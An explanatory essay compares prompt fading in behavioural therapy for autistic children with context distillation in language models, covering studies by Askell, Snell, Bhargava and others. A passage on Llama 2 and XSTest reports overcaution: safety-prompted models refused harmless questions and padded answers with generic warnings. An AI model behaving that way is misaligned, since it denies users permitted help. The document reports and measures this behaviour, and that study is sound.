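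The order in which a trainer removes the exaggeration also matters. Schreibman and Charlop (1981), in *S+ versus S− Fading in Prompting Procedures with Autistic Children*, taught eight autistic children two discriminations each. For one, they first changed the correct stimulus step by step while keeping the incorrect one constant. For the other, they did the reverse. Seven of the eight children learned significantly faster, and with fewer errors, when the correct stimulus changed first. Similarly, Fields's pigeons learned about the lines when he dimmed the rewarded color but not when he dimmed only the unrewarded one. The cause may be different, though. Schreibman and Charlop related their result to research on novelty, and a child who is drawn to whatever has just changed would be drawn to the correct answer.

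### When the color fades and the child still follows it

An extra-stimulus prompt can be worse than no prompt. A year after Schreibman's experiment, researchers taught a group of typically developing children to tell colors apart, then used the colors as prompts for four new discriminations. A second group, also typically developing, worked on the same four by trial and error and learned more of them than the prompted group did.

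The researchers also used the color prompts with autistic children, who failed to transfer more often than the typically developing children. The autistic children generally kept responding to the color as it faded.

The Rescorla-Wagner formula suggests why this would prevent learning. The earlier pigeon example assumed that halving the brightness of the red also halves its contribution. But if a child is just as confident when the red is a faint pink, the color's contribution is still 1, and the new cue gains nothing until the color disappears. The child then has to learn the new cue from scratch, like a pigeon after an abrupt switch. Fading can therefore help only if the weaker prompt also has weaker control. A trainer can't judge this by looking at the materials, because a change that seems large to the trainer may make no difference to the child.

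Children in both prompted groups who had failed to learn with the colors later learned the same discriminations without a prompt. This is in tension with Schreibman's finding that autistic children usually failed when unprompted. The tasks may have been easier, or the children may have learned something during the prompted trials that helped them later. No autistic children started with trial and error, so it isn't clear that the colors left them worse off than they would have been without a prompt. The evidence of harm is stronger for the typically developing children, because one group of them never had the prompt.

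### Responding to only one cue

Psychologists in this period thought that many autistic children had trouble with extra prompts because of overselectivity, in which only some of the cues present control a person's behavior. *Examination of the prevalence of stimulus overselectivity in children with ASD* (Rieth, Stahmer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a child who recognizes someone only by their glasses. If a child responds to only one cue at a time, and that cue is a pointing finger, the letters may never gain control of the child's behavior.

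Overselectivity and blocking can both cause a child to respond to the finger prompt but not to the letter. Blocking depends on what the child has already learned about the finger, whereas an overselective child may ignore one of two cues even if both are new and equally informative.

If overselectivity is the problem, teaching children to use two cues at once should make an extra prompt work. *Teaching Autistic Children to Use Extra-Stimulus Prompts* (Schreibman, Charlop and Koegel, 1982) tested this with four autistic children who had failed to learn a complex visual discrimination, both by trial and error and with a pointing prompt that the trainer faded. The researchers then trained them on tasks that required two cues. For example, a child who is rewarded for choosing a green cube, but not a green pyramid or an orange cube, can't succeed by color or shape alone. After this training, all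 four children transferred from the pointing prompt.

This supports the explanation fairly directly, because once the researchers changed how the children attended to cues, the same sort of prompt began to work. HJ, the boy who kept waiting for Touchette's red key, had needed separate teaching on the lines, but these four children seem to have learned something more general. However, all four received the training, so extra practice might account for some of the improvement.

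Overselectivity now seems much less common among autistic children than it did in early studies, which consistently found it in about 80% of them. Rieth and colleagues tested 42 children aged 3 to 10 who were receiving special education for autism. They first taught each child to choose between a green cube and an orange pyramid. They then used a green T and an orange T to test whether the child had learned the color, and a pink cube and a pink pyramid to test for shape. Eight children (19%) chose correctly on one test but were at chance on the other. Four had learned only the color and four only the shape. Six other children never reached the point where the tests could be interpreted, and without them the proportion is 8 in 36, or 22%.

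Rieth and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop. Doctors now diagnose autism in children with milder difficulties, and many programs teach children to use several features at once. The researchers also included only children who understood language at least as well as a typical three-year-old, because typically developing children are often overselective before that age. Some children in the early studies may have been overselective because of their developmental level rather than autism. The block task was also about as easy as possible, with two features and two choices, so a harder one might have shown overselectivity in more children.

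Teachers now have less reason to expect every autistic child to fail with a pointing prompt. Niland (2023), in *An Assessment of Digital Stimulus Prompts to Teach Conditional Discriminations*, compared pointing and motion prompts in tablet lessons for three autistic children. Two learned with both prompts in about the same time, though Niland had to adjust the procedure along the way. The third learned with neither.

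Niland classed motion as a within-stimulus prompt, but unlike the huge bar on the E, motion lets a child choose correctly without noticing what the moving stimulus looks like. It may therefore have the same weakness as pointing, so the similar results for the two prompts are weak evidence about whether exaggerating the relevant feature helps. The results do show that pointing can work for some autistic children, which none of the discriminations in Schreibman's extra-stimulus condition showed.

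### Treating dependence that already exists

Some children learn to rely on a prompt before anyone tries to remove it. A child may ask for milk only when an adult says "What do you want?", even though the question doesn't mention milk. Behavior analysts call this prompt dependence, and it can for years keep a child from doing useful things alone. Adults may strengthen it without meaning to. As Lynn McClannahan and Patricia Krantz pointed out in a 1999 book on autism, a child who waits for an instruction, follows it and gets a reward is also rewarded for waiting.

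Gorgan (2017), in *An Assessment of Treatment Options for Pre-existing Prompt Dependence in Children*, found plenty of research on preventing prompt dependence but only one earlier study of treating it, with one participant. That participant made requests only after hearing something like "If you want this, ask me for it." When the experimenters faded the sentence, the participant began to make two different requests without it.

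Gorgan's own experiment included four children, aged 4 to 16, whose parents said they needed frequent prompts. For each task, a child had to respond correctly at least 80% of the time after a prompt and no more than 20% of the time without one. By the measure defined earlier, that is a residual dependence of at least 60 percentage points.

Ralph, who was 16 and had a cognitive delay, needed spoken prompts to do his laundry, clean the bathroom and make a microwave meal. The other three, Benny, Mario and Finn, were autistic. They could name a toy animal and what it was doing, but they didn't combine the two into a phrase such as "frog jumping" unless the experimenter said it first.

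Gorgan assigned different tasks or phrases to three treatments, which she alternated, and to a control condition with no treatment:

- Prompt fading: the experimenter waited five seconds and then gave the prompt, which became shorter over time, from "frog jumping" to "frog ju" to "fr". Prompted and unprompted responses earned the same reward.
- Differential reinforcement: the experimenter also waited five seconds and then gave the full prompt. A prompted response earned only praise, while an unprompted one earned praise and a snack, token or toy.
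- Extended response interval: the experimenter waited ten seconds and gave no prompt. Only unprompted responses earned a reward.

A child mastered a task by responding correctly without a prompt on at least 80% of trials in two sessions in a row. For the three younger boys, who had nine trials per session, this meant at least eight correct responses in each. The table gives the number of sessions needed, and the minutes of instruction where Gorgan reports them.

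| Child | Prompt fading | Differential reinforcement | Extended response interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ralph, 16 | 8 sessions | Not mastered | 4 sessions |
| Benny, 14 | Not mastered | 6 sessions (28 min) | Not mastered |
| Mario, 5 | 5 sessions (33 min) | 8 sessions (48 min) | 5 sessions (31 min) |
| Finn, 4 | 4 sessions (32 min) | 5 sessions (31 min) | 7 sessions (34 min) |

Ralph probably already knew what to do and was waiting to be told. Once the prompts stopped, he learned to dry his laundry on his own in four sessions. He hadn't mastered the microwave meal under differential reinforcement, but when Gorgan switched that task to the extended response interval, Ralph mastered it in two sessions. Since the task was the same, its difficulty can't explain the change. Someone learning a 12-step chore from scratch would be unlikely to master it that quickly without being told the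 next step.

Benny rarely answered correctly without prompts, and fading brought him close to mastery but not to it. When Gorgan switched the phrases from the fading condition to differential reinforcement, he mastered them in three sessions, which suggests that he had learned them but had no reason to answer before the prompt. The phrases from the extended response interval took 45 more sessions of treatment, and Gorgan had to add a step in which the experimenter repeated a failed trial until Benny answered correctly. She suspected that he had practiced his mistakes while nobody was prompting him. Terrace's pigeons that made errors while learning the lines also kept making them afterward, so removing the prompt too early may cause lasting errors.

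Mario reached mastery in the prompt-fading condition before Gorgan had shortened the prompt at all, so fading can't have been responsible. He had five seconds to answer before hearing the full phrase. For him, the condition was in effect a delayed prompt with equal rewards, and it worked about as well as having no prompt.

Finn's results provide very little evidence about the treatments, because he also mastered the control phrases in three sessions without any treatment. He may have already known all the phrases, or learned from one condition that he should answer first in the others. The ranking of his treatments also depends on the measure, since fading took the fewest sessions and differential reinforcement the fewest minutes. Gorgan and her supervisor, Tiffany Kodak, published a version of the experiment in 2019 with three participants, whose results match those of Ralph, Benny and Mario.

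The word "dependence" may cover two problems here. Oppenheimer and colleagues, who found people waiting for a red key they no longer needed, called people prompt dependent only if they had learned the skill and still waited. Gorgan's entry test showed that the children responded after a prompt and not before, but not that they had learned the skill. A boy can repeat "frog jumping" by copying the sounds, so his prompted score doesn't show whether he could ever say it on his own. This difference may be why the same treatment was the fastest for Ralph and nearly useless for Benny.

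In an earlier experiment that Gorgan describes, Cividini-Motta and Ahearn (2013) taught new skills to four autistic people who tended to wait for prompts. None of them learned when prompted and unprompted responses earned the same reward. Three did best when a prompted response earned a less attractive reward, and one did best when it earned nothing. Mario and Ralph mastered their tasks under prompt fading with equal rewards, so not everyone needs unequal rewards.

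### Scarlett and the "Toys, please" button

Waiting for a prompt had more serious consequences for Scarlett, a 16-year-old autistic girl who spoke little or not at all. She hit and bit herself, partly to get toys back when someone took them away. *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior* describes an attempt to teach her to press "Toys, please" on a tablet instead. If she could do so only when a therapist told her to, she would have no good way to ask for her toys without a prompt.

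The therapists first tried delaying the prompt, starting with no delay and lengthening it across sessions. Scarlett sometimes pressed the button before the prompt, but never in the last eight sessions of this phase. She also made fewer prompted requests as the delay grew. The therapists restarted the prompt with an 18-second delay, but when they lengthened the delay again, her prompted requests fell again and her unprompted ones did not increase.

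The researchers then alternated four treatments in five-minute sessions. In the first, the therapist shortened the spoken prompt from "Press the button" to "P" and then to nothing. In the second, the extended response interval, the therapist gave no prompt. In the third, differential reinforcement, Scarlett got the toys whether or not her request was prompted, but she also got the therapist's attention if it was unprompted. In the fourth, the therapist guided her finger to the button if she had not pressed it within 15 seconds. The researchers thought she might press it sooner to avoid being touched, since she also hurt herself to get away from social contact.

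The averages, in responses per minute, were:

| Treatment | Unprompted requests | Prompted requests | Self-injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fading the spoken prompt | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Differential reinforcement | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Physical guidance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Extended response interval | 0.3 | None possible | 1.4 |

Under fading, about 27% of Scarlett's requests were unprompted (0.3 out of 1.1), compared with about 43% under physical guidance (0.6 out of 1.4). She had little to gain in the fading sessions by asking before the prompt. Each request gave her the toys for 30 seconds, so even if she always waited 15 seconds for the prompt and then responded at once, she would have them two thirds of the time. Under physical guidance the wait was the same, but at the end of it someone would take hold of her finger.

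Scarlett's trial of fading was short. The therapists ran about 32 sessions across the four treatments, or about eight of each, and one pass from the full sentence to silence took five sessions, so she went through fewer than two full passes. Fading also came with the least self-injury, so a family might reasonably prefer it despite the slower progress.

With the extended response interval, Scarlett made no unprompted requests until about halfway through. Her unprompted requests under physical guidance became more frequent at almost the same time. She was learning to press the same button in all four treatments, so what she learned in one could easily have carried over to the others, even though the therapists wore a different colored shirt for each. The researchers acknowledge this problem. Gorgan reduced it by using different tasks for different treatments, though Finn's results suggest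 even this may not be enough.

After the comparison, the therapists used only the extended response interval. Scarlett made many unprompted requests and rarely hurt herself, except in a few sessions. The therapists then returned to the original baseline, in which she got the toys after hurting herself. Her self-injury became frequent again, but she kept making unprompted requests. When the therapists brought back the extended response interval, her self-injury fell to zero and her requests remained frequent.

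The reversal is good evidence that her self-injury depended on whether it got her the toys. But the therapists never brought the prompt back to see whether she would ask even more often with it, so we don't know how much she still depended on it. The therapist also began each session without prompts by reminding her that she could press "Toys, please" if she wanted her toys. The baseline procedure doesn't seem to have included this reminder, and she kept asking there, so she probably didn't need it by then. Testing whether the missing toys alone could prompt her to ask would still require leaving the reminder out from the beginning.

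### Which way of fading works best

Larger collections of studies give some support to Schreibman's advice to build the prompt into the natural cue. *A Review of Prompt-Fading Procedures* found an advantage for prompts in the materials over prompts from the instructor. According to Niland, this finding is based on eight experiments. In six of them, control passed to the natural cue faster when the prompt was in the materials.

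A second review, *A Review of Prompt-Fading Procedures, Part II* (2020), examined experiments that changed one part of a procedure rather than compared whole procedures. It also favors fading within the natural cue. It recommends letting learners set their own pace and requiring an observing response, an action that makes the learner attend to the natural cue before answering. The learner who stopped waiting once the task required repeating the spoken name was making an observing response. The review's results were generally consistent, although some recommendations have more evidence than others.

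Researchers agree much less about the order in which instructors should give their own prompts. Niland describes a 2016 experiment in which Cengher and colleagues used physical guidance to teach three autistic children to follow simple instructions. All three learned when the guidance started strong and weakened, and none learned when it started weak and strengthened. But when Schnell and others (2019) taught three autistic children to match spoken words to pictures, the weak-to-strong (least-to-most) order was the most efficient for every child.

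Together, the two experiments suggest that the task or the details of the procedure matter, though either one alone would suggest a clear rule. In the 2016 experiment, a child who started with little help had to make errors on two trials in a row before the help increased. A child who gets more help within the same trial, as in the earlier example with the picture cards, has less chance to practice a wrong answer. The children themselves may also have differed, since each experiment included just three.

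Many researchers have responded by testing several methods on each learner and then using the best one. Seaver and Bourret (2014) did this with ten children learning to build block structures, and no single type of prompt or way of fading worked for all of them. When they taught five of the children new structures, each child's most efficient method was again better than the least efficient one. Gorgan reports, only informally, that Benny's and Ralph's results also helped with other tasks at home.

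Such tests are a sensible use of single-case experiments, which can show convincingly that a treatment works for a particular child. These experiments are much less reliable for predicting how often it will work for other children. When an experiment has only three or four children, one or two of them can reverse the ranking of treatments.

Like the studies of unequal rewards, most of these experiments measured how fast children learned more than how independent of the prompt they became. A child who reaches Gorgan's standard with 80% correct unprompted responses might still get 100% with a prompt, which would leave 20 percentage points of dependence. In two of her treatments, the prompt was still available whenever a child didn't answer in time. A method could look better in such a comparison because it got a child to 80% quickly, even if a slower one would leave the child less dependent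 on the prompt a month later.

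## The first context distillation experiments

The earliest experiments on context distillation did not use fading. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to distill, all at once, the 14 conversations that made their language model act like a polite assistant.

Terrace's pigeons made many errors when he removed the color all at once. Unlike Terrace, people who train language models can calculate, for every word of any text, how the model would have responded with the prompt, and then train it toward that response without the prompt.

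### The distillation loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Askell and colleagues used this one:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

- C is the context, in this case the 14 conversations. It stays the same throughout training.
- X is a passage from a large collection of text.
- p₀ is the original model, whose weights stay fixed. p₀(X | C) is the probability it gives to X when C comes first, so this is the teacher.
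- θ stands for the student's weights, and p_θ(X) is the probability the student gives to X without the context.
- D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

Take a single token, and suppose that only two answers are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5 each. To find the divergence, divide the teacher's probability for each answer by the student's, take the natural logarithm, multiply by the teacher's probability, and add up the results:

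0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. If the student moved to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would fall to about 0.04, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it would be zero. The loss is greatest when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher would probably write. (Some later methods swap the two models in the formula, which gives the reverse KL, and train on text that the student has written itself.)

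The formula also shows why the student has to work without the context. If the student started as a copy of the teacher and had the same conversations in its input, it would give the same probabilities. The divergence would be zero and training would change nothing, much as the line gained no strength in the Rescorla-Wagner example while the red key fully predicted food.

When the student's input omits the conversations, its probabilities differ from the teacher's. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. With this loss, training changes each score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which here is +0.4 for one answer and −0.4 for the other. If one training step changed the scores by exactly those amounts, the student's probability for the first answer would rise from 0.5 to about 0.69, and the divergence would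 fall from 0.37 to about 0.13. The missing conversations can't block this learning, although other cues in the student's input still can.

Askell and colleagues ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on a mixture of ordinary training text and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. They put the 14 conversations before each passage. At every position, they saved the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens and combined all the others into one category. They then trained student models of every size to match these 51 probabilities.

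The smaller students were therefore learning from a much larger model as well as from the conversations, so any improvement may have come partly from the larger model.

### Training on the text of the context

Training the model directly on the conversations would be a simpler way to get them into the weights, but as the counting example showed, training on a text doesn't have the same effect as putting it in the context.

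Fourteen conversations are also very little text for training a large model, and repeating them many times could damage its other abilities. Distillation uses the conversations only as context, so the training text can be as long and varied as the researchers like. At each position, the student learns from the probabilities of many possible tokens, not just the one that came next.

Askell and colleagues found that distillation worked better than training on the conversations, but the advantage became much smaller when they added a short prompt of two conversations before the test questions. The model trained on the conversations had apparently learned something useful that it didn't show without a prompt. Testing it both with and without the prompt was therefore necessary to see what it had learned and how much it still depended on a prompt.

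*Prompt Injection* (Choi, Jo and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with a much smaller, 220-million-parameter model. (The title is confusing now, because "prompt injection" usually means an attack that slips instructions into a model's input.) The researchers wanted a model to work without being given a description of the character it should play, the layout of a database, or the instructions for a task.

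Their simpler method hid 15% of the words in the context and trained the model to fill them in. A variation gradually increased this to 70%. The model was practicing how to reconstruct the context, not how to do the task without it, so this method only resembles fading. Their other method was distillation. Because they assumed there were no training examples for a new context, they first trained a separate model to invent suitable inputs, such as questions someone might ask about the database. The teacher was given the context when it responded to these inputs, and the student learned to match the teacher without the context.

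Choi and colleagues scored their methods with the formula for the share transferred, except that they counted negative values as zero. Their methods clearly outperformed the model without the context and sometimes came close to the model with it, but overall the researchers still found a "non-trivial gap".

### The assistant without its conversations

To test the assistant, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 questions on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a few other topics, each with a better and a worse response. They measured how often a model favored the better one. Prompting with the conversations improved the scores, especially for larger models, and distillation preserved much of this benefit. Across all their evaluations, they judged that distillation did about as well as prompting in many cases but not all.

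The effect also varied with model size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would tend to repeat common falsehoods more often. Distillation slightly improved the scores of the largest models.

Lambada tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, which is less related to being a good assistant. Both the conversations and distillation made the models slightly worse at this, by a similar amount at every size. The student therefore seems to have acquired a drawback of the context as well as its benefits. Changes in spacing and punctuation in the Lambada passages affected the scores much more than the conversations did.

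The researchers also had the models complete sentences and used an automatic detector to rate how toxic the results were. When the beginning of the sentence was harmless, the conversations and distillation reduced toxicity by about the same amount. When the beginning was toxic, both reduced toxicity more in larger models, starting at around 12 billion parameters.

But this comparison wasn't fair to the unmodified model, which received only the beginning of a sentence. The model with the conversations and the distilled model received it as part of a dialogue in which the user asked for a non-toxic ending and the assistant agreed to provide one. That request may account for some or even most of the reduction. The request was also a strong new prompt, so the toxicity results are weak evidence of how the distilled model would behave on its own.

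Paid workers compared the models more directly by chatting with two at once and choosing the more helpful and honest response. They preferred the model with the full set of example conversations in its context to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which the researchers called weak evidence that distillation had lost something. A model with only one example conversation did about as well as the distilled model. Against the model with the full set, it won 44% of comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion.

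We can't calculate the share transferred from these comparisons, because the researchers never tested a model with neither the conversations nor distillation. They left it out because it would probably not have kept to the dialogue format. We can't calculate residual dependence either, because that would require testing the distilled model with the conversations back in its prompt.

### Instructions, examples and written reasoning

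Askell and colleagues distilled one fixed text. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalized the method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. They gave the teacher model detailed instructions, which could include worked examples and explanations, and sometimes had it write out its reasoning before the answer. They then trained the student model to produce only the final answer from little more than the task itself.

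Suppose the task is 47 + 85. The teacher adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, adds 4, 8 and 1 to get 13, and answers 132. The researchers delete everything except the 132 and train the student to give that answer straight after the question. The student therefore has to answer without the instructions in the teacher's input or the steps in the teacher's output. This method removes all the steps at once, though later researchers have also removed them gradually.

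The researchers usually had a model generate the practice inputs, and by default they trained the student on 4,096 of them. The table gives their main results and the share transferred, which is calculated from their scores.

| Help given to the teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share transferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task instructions with examples | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 | 75% |
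| Four database examples | 0.3 | 22.1 | 27.7 | 80% |
| Eight database examples | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 99% |
| Written steps for addition, small model | 0 | 94.7 | 93 | 102% |
| Written steps for addition, larger model | 1 | 17 | 97 | 17% |

The first row shows average scores on ten language tasks, measured by how closely the model's wording matched reference answers. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

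For the language tasks, the student's input contained no instructions. Before training, it had no information about which task to do, so its low starting score is not surprising. After training, it recovered three quarters of the benefit of the instructions while processing about one eleventh as many tokens.

In a related experiment, the researchers kept the instructions and examples in the student's input and removed only the explanations of why the example answers were right or wrong. Distillation tended to help the student more on tasks where the explanations helped the teacher more, with a correlation of 0.75 across the ten tasks. This would be expected if the benefit of the explanations transferred. However, both improvements were measured from the same starting score, so random error in that score would have moved both in the same direction and could have produced part of the correlation.

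The database examples came from SPIDER, a test in which a model turns an English question into a database query. With eight examples, distillation scored 27.9%, while training directly on those examples scored 18.9%. This difference of nine percentage points is the 9% improvement that Snell and colleagues emphasize.

The comparison favored direct training in one respect, because the researchers trained for 25 passes through the eight examples and reported the best pass. But direct training used only those examples, while the distilled student also trained on newly invented questions that the teacher had answered. The result shows that a model can turn a few examples into much more training material for itself, but not that matching a teacher works better than learning from the same number of correct answers. The teacher got only 28.2% right, so even a student with nearly complete transfer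 was wrong most of the time.

Distillation also let the researchers use more examples than fit in a model's input. For four databases with long descriptions, the input had room for only four examples. The researchers left four in the student's input and distilled from teachers that each had a different four from a set of eight. The student's score rose from 14.2% to 16.2%. Because the student still had examples in its prompt, it makes more sense to ask how much distillation added to the prompt than whether it replaced it.

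The small model learned to add numbers of up to eight digits without writing any steps, and it slightly outperformed its teacher. Two other training methods did less well with the same amount of data. Training on the written steps first and then on direct answers reached 72%, and training on both together reached 61%.

With a larger, general-purpose model, only 17% of the direct answers were correct after distillation. The model's size may not be the reason, because the two experiments differed in several ways. To preserve the larger model's ability to follow instructions, the researchers mixed 10,000 addition problems with about 65,000 examples of other tasks and trained the model on the mixture only three times. Its score for following instructions hardly changed, but addition made up only a small part of its training. It also improved from 17% to 30% on simple word problems, such as how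 many turkeys two people have altogether, so what it learned wasn't limited to the format used in training.

### What the student still has in its input

Snell and colleagues usually leave the student a minimal prompt, with just enough text to make clear what it should do. For the addition problems given to the larger model, this prompt was a description of the task and two examples with direct answers. The student's score after distillation therefore still reflects some help from the prompt. If the minimal prompt cues the trained behavior, removing the prompt could remove the behavior too.

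One of their experiments tested whether such a prompt controls the response. They assigned a number to each of four tasks and trained a student to do the right task from only the number and an input, while the teacher had the full instructions. They then shuffled the numbers and trained the student again. A student could succeed either by using the number or by learning that movie reviews, say, always call for one task and news articles for another.

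To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers gave the student the wrong number and checked whether it still did the task that usually went with the input. If the number controlled the response, it would rarely do that task.

| How the researchers trained the student | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy on the usual task with the wrong number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before distillation | 49% | 48% |
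| Each number with one type of input | 68% | 61% |
| Each number with all types of input | 70% | 16% |

The two trained students look almost the same when given the right number. One was trained with each number always appearing with its own type of input. Changing the number made little difference to this student because it was mostly responding to the input. For the other, the researchers paired every number with every type of input, so only the number identified the task, and it gained much more control. But that control was uneven across the four tasks, and accuracy at choosing titles for stories was still 44% with the wrong number.

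This resembles Westbrook and Miles's experiment, in which a tone gained little control over pigeons' pecking as long as a light was equally informative. In both cases, a cue that was always present during training did not necessarily control the response, and this would not have shown in the learners' scores on ordinary trials.

A minimal prompt can therefore be a remaining cue, but this isn't always a failure of transfer. If a developer will always put the number in front of the input, the number is part of the ordinary situation and works as a natural cue. A father wants dirty hands to be enough to make his daughter wash them, but someone who gives a model a movie review may want a translation, not a rating. A student that rates any review it is given, without needing instructions, can be worse than one that still needs the number, because it is less responsive to what the user wants.

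Askell and colleagues left a smaller cue in place. Their training text included labels that marked who was speaking, and they put the same kind of labels around the question and answer when they tested the distilled models on TruthfulQA. Chatbot software adds such labels automatically, so the user wouldn't notice them. But the TruthfulQA results can't show whether the model would act like an assistant without the labels.

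### When the behavior spreads too far

A distilled behavior can also appear where it doesn't belong. Snell and colleagues distilled statements of altered facts into a model. In an invented example, the teacher's context might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The student should then answer "Rome" however someone words the question, but it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

When the researchers reworded the altered facts, the student gave the new answer more weight than the old one 79% of the time, up from 34% before distillation and slightly above the teacher's 73%. But on other facts that should have stayed the same, its score fell from 80% to 48%. Part of this drop came from the teacher, which scored only 58% with the altered fact in its context. The new behavior transferred very well but was much less selective than it should have been.

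*Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's chat models of the same name, describes a similar problem with safety instructions. Meta's researchers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a request, had the model answer, and then trained it to give the same answer without the sentence. When they did this for ordinary requests, the model's answers got worse and it refused more requests that it should have answered, so they used the method only on requests written to provoke unsafe answers. Even there, if the model's original answer was good, the new one was often less relevant and full of generic warnings. The researchers therefore scored both answers with another model, trained on human judgments of safety, and kept the new answer only if it scored higher. This rule helped most where the original answer was very poor. A vaguer answer could still pass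 if it seemed safer, because the scores measured safety rather than helpfulness.

After all this training, a safety prompt still affected the Llama 2 chat models. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, note that Meta's evaluations of these models always included one. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version 400 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm. Without the safety prompt, 2.75% of the answers received the worst rating, compared with none when it was included.

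The markers that show where a user's instruction begins and ends seemed to matter more. In plain text without the markers or the safety prompt, 11.75% of the answers received the worst rating. Some of the model's safe behavior disappeared when its input lacked the usual markers.

The safety prompt also made the models refuse harmless requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked the 70-billion-parameter version 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. The model completely refused 38% of them with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it. The prompt still had considerable control over the model, and adding it back made the model worse on these questions.

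Neither test isolates the effect of context distillation. Meta had also trained the models on safe answers written by people and on human judgments of their responses, and the system prompt differed from the short sentences used in distillation. Röttger and colleagues report that Meta stopped using the system prompt by default after they and others criticized the unnecessary refusals.

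## Later distillation: what remains when the context is removed or returned

Askell and colleagues never put the 14 conversations back in their distilled model's prompt. In 2024, two groups did return the context to their student models. In one case the context was instructions and worked examples, and in the other it was documents. A 2026 experiment changed whose text the student learns from, and its students did better without the context than the original models did with it.

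### Turning a context into weights

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, used the same KL divergence as Askell and colleagues, but applied it to responses that the teacher wrote with the context in its input, usually to questions from an existing dataset. Training adjusted only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and often took as little as five minutes. Later theory gives some reason to expect that changes to the weights can reproduce a context's effect, since *Transmuting prompts into weights* builds on a 2025 finding that a prompt's influence can be written mathematically as implicit changes to the weights.

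One context told the model to be always sad. During training, the student's responses became steadily more negative, starting at the original model's level without the context and ending near its level with the context. According to Bhargava and colleagues, the half-trained model gave moderately sad replies throughout, rather than a mix of neutral and very sad ones. A developer who wants a mildly gloomy model can therefore stop training early.

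This looks a little like fading, but the student's sadness changed gradually, not the amount of context in its input. Stopping early seems riskier with facts. In preliminary tests, students that had only partly learned a news item sometimes made up related information.

When the context was an instruction, fully trained students came within 8% of the original model with that context. When the context was a set of worked examples, they came within 1.4 percentage points on all six benchmarks, which covered math, programming, science and common sense.

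The researchers also distilled two news items about Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, whose arrest and release in August 2024 came after the model's training data ended. They tested the model on 20 questions. The share transferred, shown in the table, is calculated from their scores.

| News distilled | Original model without the news | Original model with the news | Student without the news | Share transferred |
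| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest | 5% | 65% | 55% | 83% |
| Release | 5% | 70% | 57.5% | 81% |
| Both, one after the other | 5% | 80% | 77.5% | 97% |

Each question is worth five points, so the gap for both items together is half a question, and the largest gap is only two and a half questions. The experiment shows that most of the information transferred, but it is too small to establish whether the true share is nearer 80% or 100%.

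A short test can also make the student look worse than it would be in use. The influence of a system prompt tends to weaken as a conversation gets longer. Bhargava and colleagues measured how well models kept to a persona over a long dialogue, and found that the original model drifted from its context while the student stayed nearly constant.

### Giving the context back

Bhargava and colleagues then gave the students back the context that had been distilled into them, and on some benchmarks the students scored higher than the original model with that context. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a student with the worked examples in its input scored 1.4 points above the 79.6% that Meta had published for the original model with the same examples. The gains on instruction following were often larger.

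By the earlier definition, a student that does better when the context returns has some residual dependence, but the first transfer may still have succeeded completely. Training compared the student without the context to the original model with it, and did not constrain what the student would do when given the context again.

Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 without the context and 0.9 with it. The context then multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1. If distillation works perfectly, the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 without the context. If returning the context also multiplies the student's odds by nine, they rise to 81:1, or a probability of about 0.99. The share transferred is 100%, but residual dependence is still about 9 percentage points.

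Real models may not combine their weights and their context so neatly. But if a girl washes her hands nine times out of ten when she sees dirt, and would wash them the tenth time if her father also reminded her, we wouldn't say that the dirt had failed to gain control. In a similar case with a model, residual dependence on the context only shows what a developer could still gain by leaving the context in.

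The researchers also tried to capture this extra gain with a method they call prompt pursuit, in which the teacher is the current student with the context in its input. The target therefore moves as the student improves. Prompt pursuit aims to match the student's current prompted performance (zero residual dependence) rather than the old prompted performance that ordinary distillation aims for (100% transfer). In preliminary tests on instruction following, it raised accuracy by 15–40% over the original model with the context. This improvement is the important part of the result, because a student could also reach zero residual dependence by ignoring the context.

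### Distilling documents

Unlike instructions, which affect how a model responds to almost anything, a document matters only for questions about its contents. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, tried to put about 200 documents at a time into a model's weights. Their four collections were Amazon reviews, Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles and Reddit posts. Each contained at least 250,000 tokens, far more than their main model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, could process at once.

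For each of 1,000 test questions per collection, the model wrote 30 practice questions from the relevant document, without access to the test question. It then answered them with the document in its input, and the researchers used those answers as the distillation text.

The usual alternative is retrieval, in which software searches the collection for passages related to the question and puts them in the model's input. Here it retrieved seven passages for each question. The researchers also tested the original model with the right document always in its input. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

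| Documents | Original model alone | Original with retrieval | Original with the right document | Student alone | Student with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 22.1 | 86.3 | 94.7 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Wikipedia | 61.2 | 95.6 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 96.7 |
| New York Times | 38.2 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 93.6 | 96.9 |
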